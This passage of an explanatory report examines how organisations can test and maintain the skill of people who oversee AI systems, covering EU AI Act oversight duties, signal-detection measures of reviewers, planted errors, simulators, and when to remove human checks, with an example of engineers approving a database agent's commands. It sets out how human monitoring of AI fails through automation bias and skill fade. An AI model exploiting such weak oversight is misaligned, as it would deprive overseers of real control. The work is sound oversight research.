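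The seven-shift minimum has also not been shown to work. Nobody has compared similar reactors with and without it, and the number is not based on measurements of how fast operators' skills fade. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations copy the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, rather than on hours.

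### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's human oversight requirements for the design of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

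Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article specifies how a deployer should establish that an overseer is competent, how the overseer should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or when to retest the overseer.

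| | Recent practice | Repeated test | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power-reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Operating test every year | 40 supervised hours |
| US airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Regular proficiency checks | Supervised takeoffs and landings |
| Overseer under the EU AI Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

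A lawyer could argue that "necessary competence" means competence on the day of the decision, and that a deployer whose overseers have lost their skill is therefore already breaking the law. But with no required test, neither the deployer nor the regulator might know. The gap is partly understandable, because the Act covers uses from recruitment to medical devices, and no single required number of shifts would suit all of them.

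*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how long a reviewer has for each case. Awareness of the bias may also achieve little, since the physicians who took a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

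These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The deployers' duties follow the same dates, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms. The booking company's server agent would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

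The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for changing the law. It also softens a more general duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. According to the regulation, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

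### Testing people with and without the AI

Gan and Gan set out a test that could fill the gap. The organisation first names the errors that matter, such as commands that delete live data, and decides what information its reviewers would still have if the AI were unavailable. Testers then collect cases that the reviewers have not seen, some with these errors and some without. Independent experts settle the right answers in advance. If real errors are too rare, the testers plant some. Reviewers judge some cases with the AI's help and others without it, and the testers count false alarms as well as misses. Months later, they repeat the test with new cases to see whether the reviewers' unaided skill has changed.

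Suppose the booking company wants its engineers to catch 90 per cent of dangerous deletions without the agent's help, while objecting to only 5 per cent of sound commands. The sensitivity they need is

d' = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.2816 + 1.6449 ≈ 2.926

Reviewer A from the earlier example, with a d' of 2.85, would narrowly miss this standard. The medium-checker team in Gan and Gan's simulation would pass if its employer tested it only with the checker running, because it then catches 91.1 per cent of errors. Without the checker, its d' is only 1.645, so it catches 50 per cent.

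The testers should also score the checker alone on the same cases. The model adds the squares of the two d' scores, about 2.71 for the unaided team and 6.25 for the checker, which gives 8.96, or a combined d' of 2.99. If the team reached a d' of only 2.55 with the checker, it would catch 82 per cent of errors instead of 91. People with no special training would do as well with the checker, so the team's expertise would have added nothing. The reviewers might be deferring to the checker or relying on the same evidence. A checker that gives only a pass or a fail, without a confidence level, would also cause some shortfall. Testing the checker again on current work can reveal whether it has got worse without anyone noticing.

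The company should set stricter standards for commands that could do more damage. To catch 99 per cent of the worst errors while objecting to only 5 per cent of sound commands of this kind, engineers would need a d' of 3.97. If the company accepted objections to 20 per cent of those sound commands, a d' of 3.17 would be enough. That may be reasonable for commands that are rare and potentially ruinous.

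The procedure also relies on someone having already sorted commands by how much damage they could do. At work, an engineer has to do this alone. The company could test this ability by asking engineers to estimate how much damage each command would do if it were wrong, without showing them the agent's description, and comparing their estimates with those of people who know the systems well.

### How little one test reveals

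With 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, the standard error of the example team's d' is about 0.25. If the team's true d' is 1.645, its measured score could easily fall between about 1.16 and 2.13. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, teams with those scores would catch 32 per cent and 68 per cent of errors.

Such a test can distinguish this team from one that meets the 90 per cent standard, but it is poor at detecting a gradual decline. Both the earlier and later results have measurement error, so d' would have to fall by about 0.7 before the company could be confident of a real decline. By then the team would be catching about 25 per cent of errors instead of 50. The test is also too imprecise for borderline decisions about individuals, since an engineer exactly at the required standard would score below it about half the time.

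At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 100 clean cases produce only about five false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Adding clean cases therefore makes the estimate more precise. With 400 clean cases and the same 100 errors, the standard error falls to 0.16.

An engineer who reviews 50 commands a day would need four working days for 200 test cases, and another four for a comparison test with the agent's help. The company could instead give each of 20 engineers 20 cases and combine the results. That would give a fair estimate for the team in a tenth of the time per person, but it would not identify an engineer who could no longer do the job.

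### Planted errors in ordinary work

A formal test measures what people can do when they try, but ordinary working conditions may not let them do it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. The study did not measure how many wrong marks they caught, but it shows how a job can leave a competent person little time to use their skills.

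Airports test screeners during ordinary work with software called threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see targets more often as a result, and the software scores their performance.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013). They gave 125 new American screeners five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5 per cent of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners were told whether they had been right. Threats were rare again in the fifth. Screeners did better in the fourth block than in the first three, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. They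 had also become more willing to flag bags, so the gain did not come only from getting better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, and the fifth immediately followed the fourth, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts or how much of it came from practice.

A good score on planted images is insufficient evidence that a whole airport checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, when software was already planting threat images in screeners' X-ray scans. The tests also covered body scanners and searches, so they do not measure the software's effect. A year later, the US Government Accountability Office found that the agency in charge had been collecting incomplete results from the planted images, much as the FAA lacked records of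 manual flying.

Training can also expose people to planted failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Half had seen the adviser fail in training, while the others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly, but the extra checking was not enough to stop people from following a false diagnosis. To benefit from checking, operators must also understand the results.

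### Simulators, first answers and unaided work

Simulators can teach skills that people no longer learn through routine work. In 2011, William McGaghie and colleagues combined 14 comparisons of medical training and found that simulation with repeated, focused practice produced much better results than traditional clinical training. The average correlation between the type of training and performance was 0.71. But these studies covered specific clinical skills, such as inserting a catheter, which a trainer can define and score more easily than suspicion of an AI system's output.

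Simulator training can also become too predictable. Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2013 that 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave ten pilots varied, unpredictable practice and another ten predictable practice in the same responses. The pilots with varied practice did better in a surprise test that required them to apply what they had learned to a new situation. Both studies are small, but they support Hawley's warning about rehearsed faults. A predictable annual test may therefore overstate how well operators would handle an unexpected fault.

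The evidence is less favourable for making people answer before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several designs intended to make people think, including one that required a first answer, with 199 participants. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with explanations alone, but they liked the designs less. In *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, that could be a change in threshold with no gain in sensitivity. Pesapane's breast radiologists also got only limited protection from making their own reading first.

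Answering before seeing the AI's answer may still be worthwhile because it makes operators do the work themselves and leaves a record of their unaided judgement, which the employer can later compare with the correct answers. That record could supply some of the cases a formal test needs without taking anyone away from their job for four days.

Short periods of manual work can restore attention. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine display while doing two other flight tasks. For the first 40 minutes, everyone missed most of the automation's failures. Some people then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than those who had never taken over.

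It is much less certain that rotation also preserves skill over years. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists were in effect already rotating, because they worked both with and without the software. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. No study has randomly assigned people who oversee AI to different amounts of unaided work and tested them months later, so a company that chooses one unaided day a week has no trial evidence for that amount.

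### When to remove the human check

All of these remedies try to make people better at checking AI decisions. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that employers should often redesign the task instead. In their view, complacency is a danger only when a system is reliable enough for people to trust it but still fails. People watch a poor system closely, and their inattention to a nearly perfect one does little harm. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training can remove the tendency to become complacent.

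Zerilli and colleagues propose that, where mistakes could be serious, a system should take over a task only if it is considerably better at it than a proficient expert. People should then leave its output alone and concentrate on the parts of the work they do better. A less reliable system can still advise a person who makes the decision, because its obvious weaknesses keep that person alert. They warn that this protection may disappear unnoticed as the system improves.

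Zerilli and colleagues' main example is New Zealand's accident compensation agency, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. In 2018 it planned to let an algorithm approve simple claims. The algorithm could not decline claims, and would pass doubtful or complicated ones to staff. Its mistakes would cost the agency money but could not deprive an injured person of support. The design thus accounted for the stakes of a decision in advance, instead of relying on a reviewer to recognise each claim that mattered. Zerilli and colleagues wrote before the system had started, so they had no results to report. New staff working with such a system would see few ordinary claims, which might make it harder for them to learn to recognise unusual ones.

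Zerilli and colleagues consider planted errors promising, but say they work by secretly making a good system less reliable. However, if a tester removes each planted error before it can do harm, the system only seems less reliable and remains as safe as before.

A very reliable system can still be worth checking if its rare errors are expensive. If one database command in 10,000 is faulty and each fault would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $50 a command. A $20 check is then worthwhile if the engineer catches more than 40 per cent of the faults. An engineer who catches 90 per cent saves an average of $45 a command, but one who catches 14 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, saves only $7, which is less than the check costs. If an automated reviewer has already stopped 89 per cent of the faults, only $5.50 of expected loss remains, and even a perfect human check would cost more than it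 saved.

These sums leave out false alarms and count the $500,000 as a loss the company can absorb. They also require the company to know the error rate, which could take years to establish. An employer could still use a measured hit rate in this way to help decide whether to retrain a reviewer or stop using one. Removing the check would also have improved decisions in the case of the Chinese trainees, who lowered the accuracy of a lung-cancer system by overruling it.

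Accuracy is not the only reason to have a person decide, however. *Justice by Algorithm* argues for strict limits on algorithms in criminal sentencing, even those that equal human judges. It argues that a sentence expresses a community's condemnation of a crime, and that using algorithms, even only to advise, threatens the value of that act. The paper therefore calls for "meaningful public control" of all sentencing decisions. On this view, greater accuracy would not settle whether an algorithm should help choose a prison term. The argument is much weaker for a server command, because approving one does not express condemnation.

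Accountability may also make people check more carefully. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Later reviewers did not consider the result conclusive. The participants also had the information they needed to do better, and holding engineers responsible for commands they cannot understand would not give them the knowledge they lack.

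A reviewer who cannot influence a decision adds no accountability. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The EDPS says that the presence of a human should not deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also describes how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group that Ofqual had set up had no power to change the algorithm.

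Someone can be responsible for a system without approving each of its actions. If the booking company finds that its engineer catches almost no errors when approving the agent's actions, it could drop the approval step and make a named manager responsible for the agent instead. That manager would need to see the agent's error rate, have the authority to shut the agent down, and know enough about the databases to recognise when to do so.
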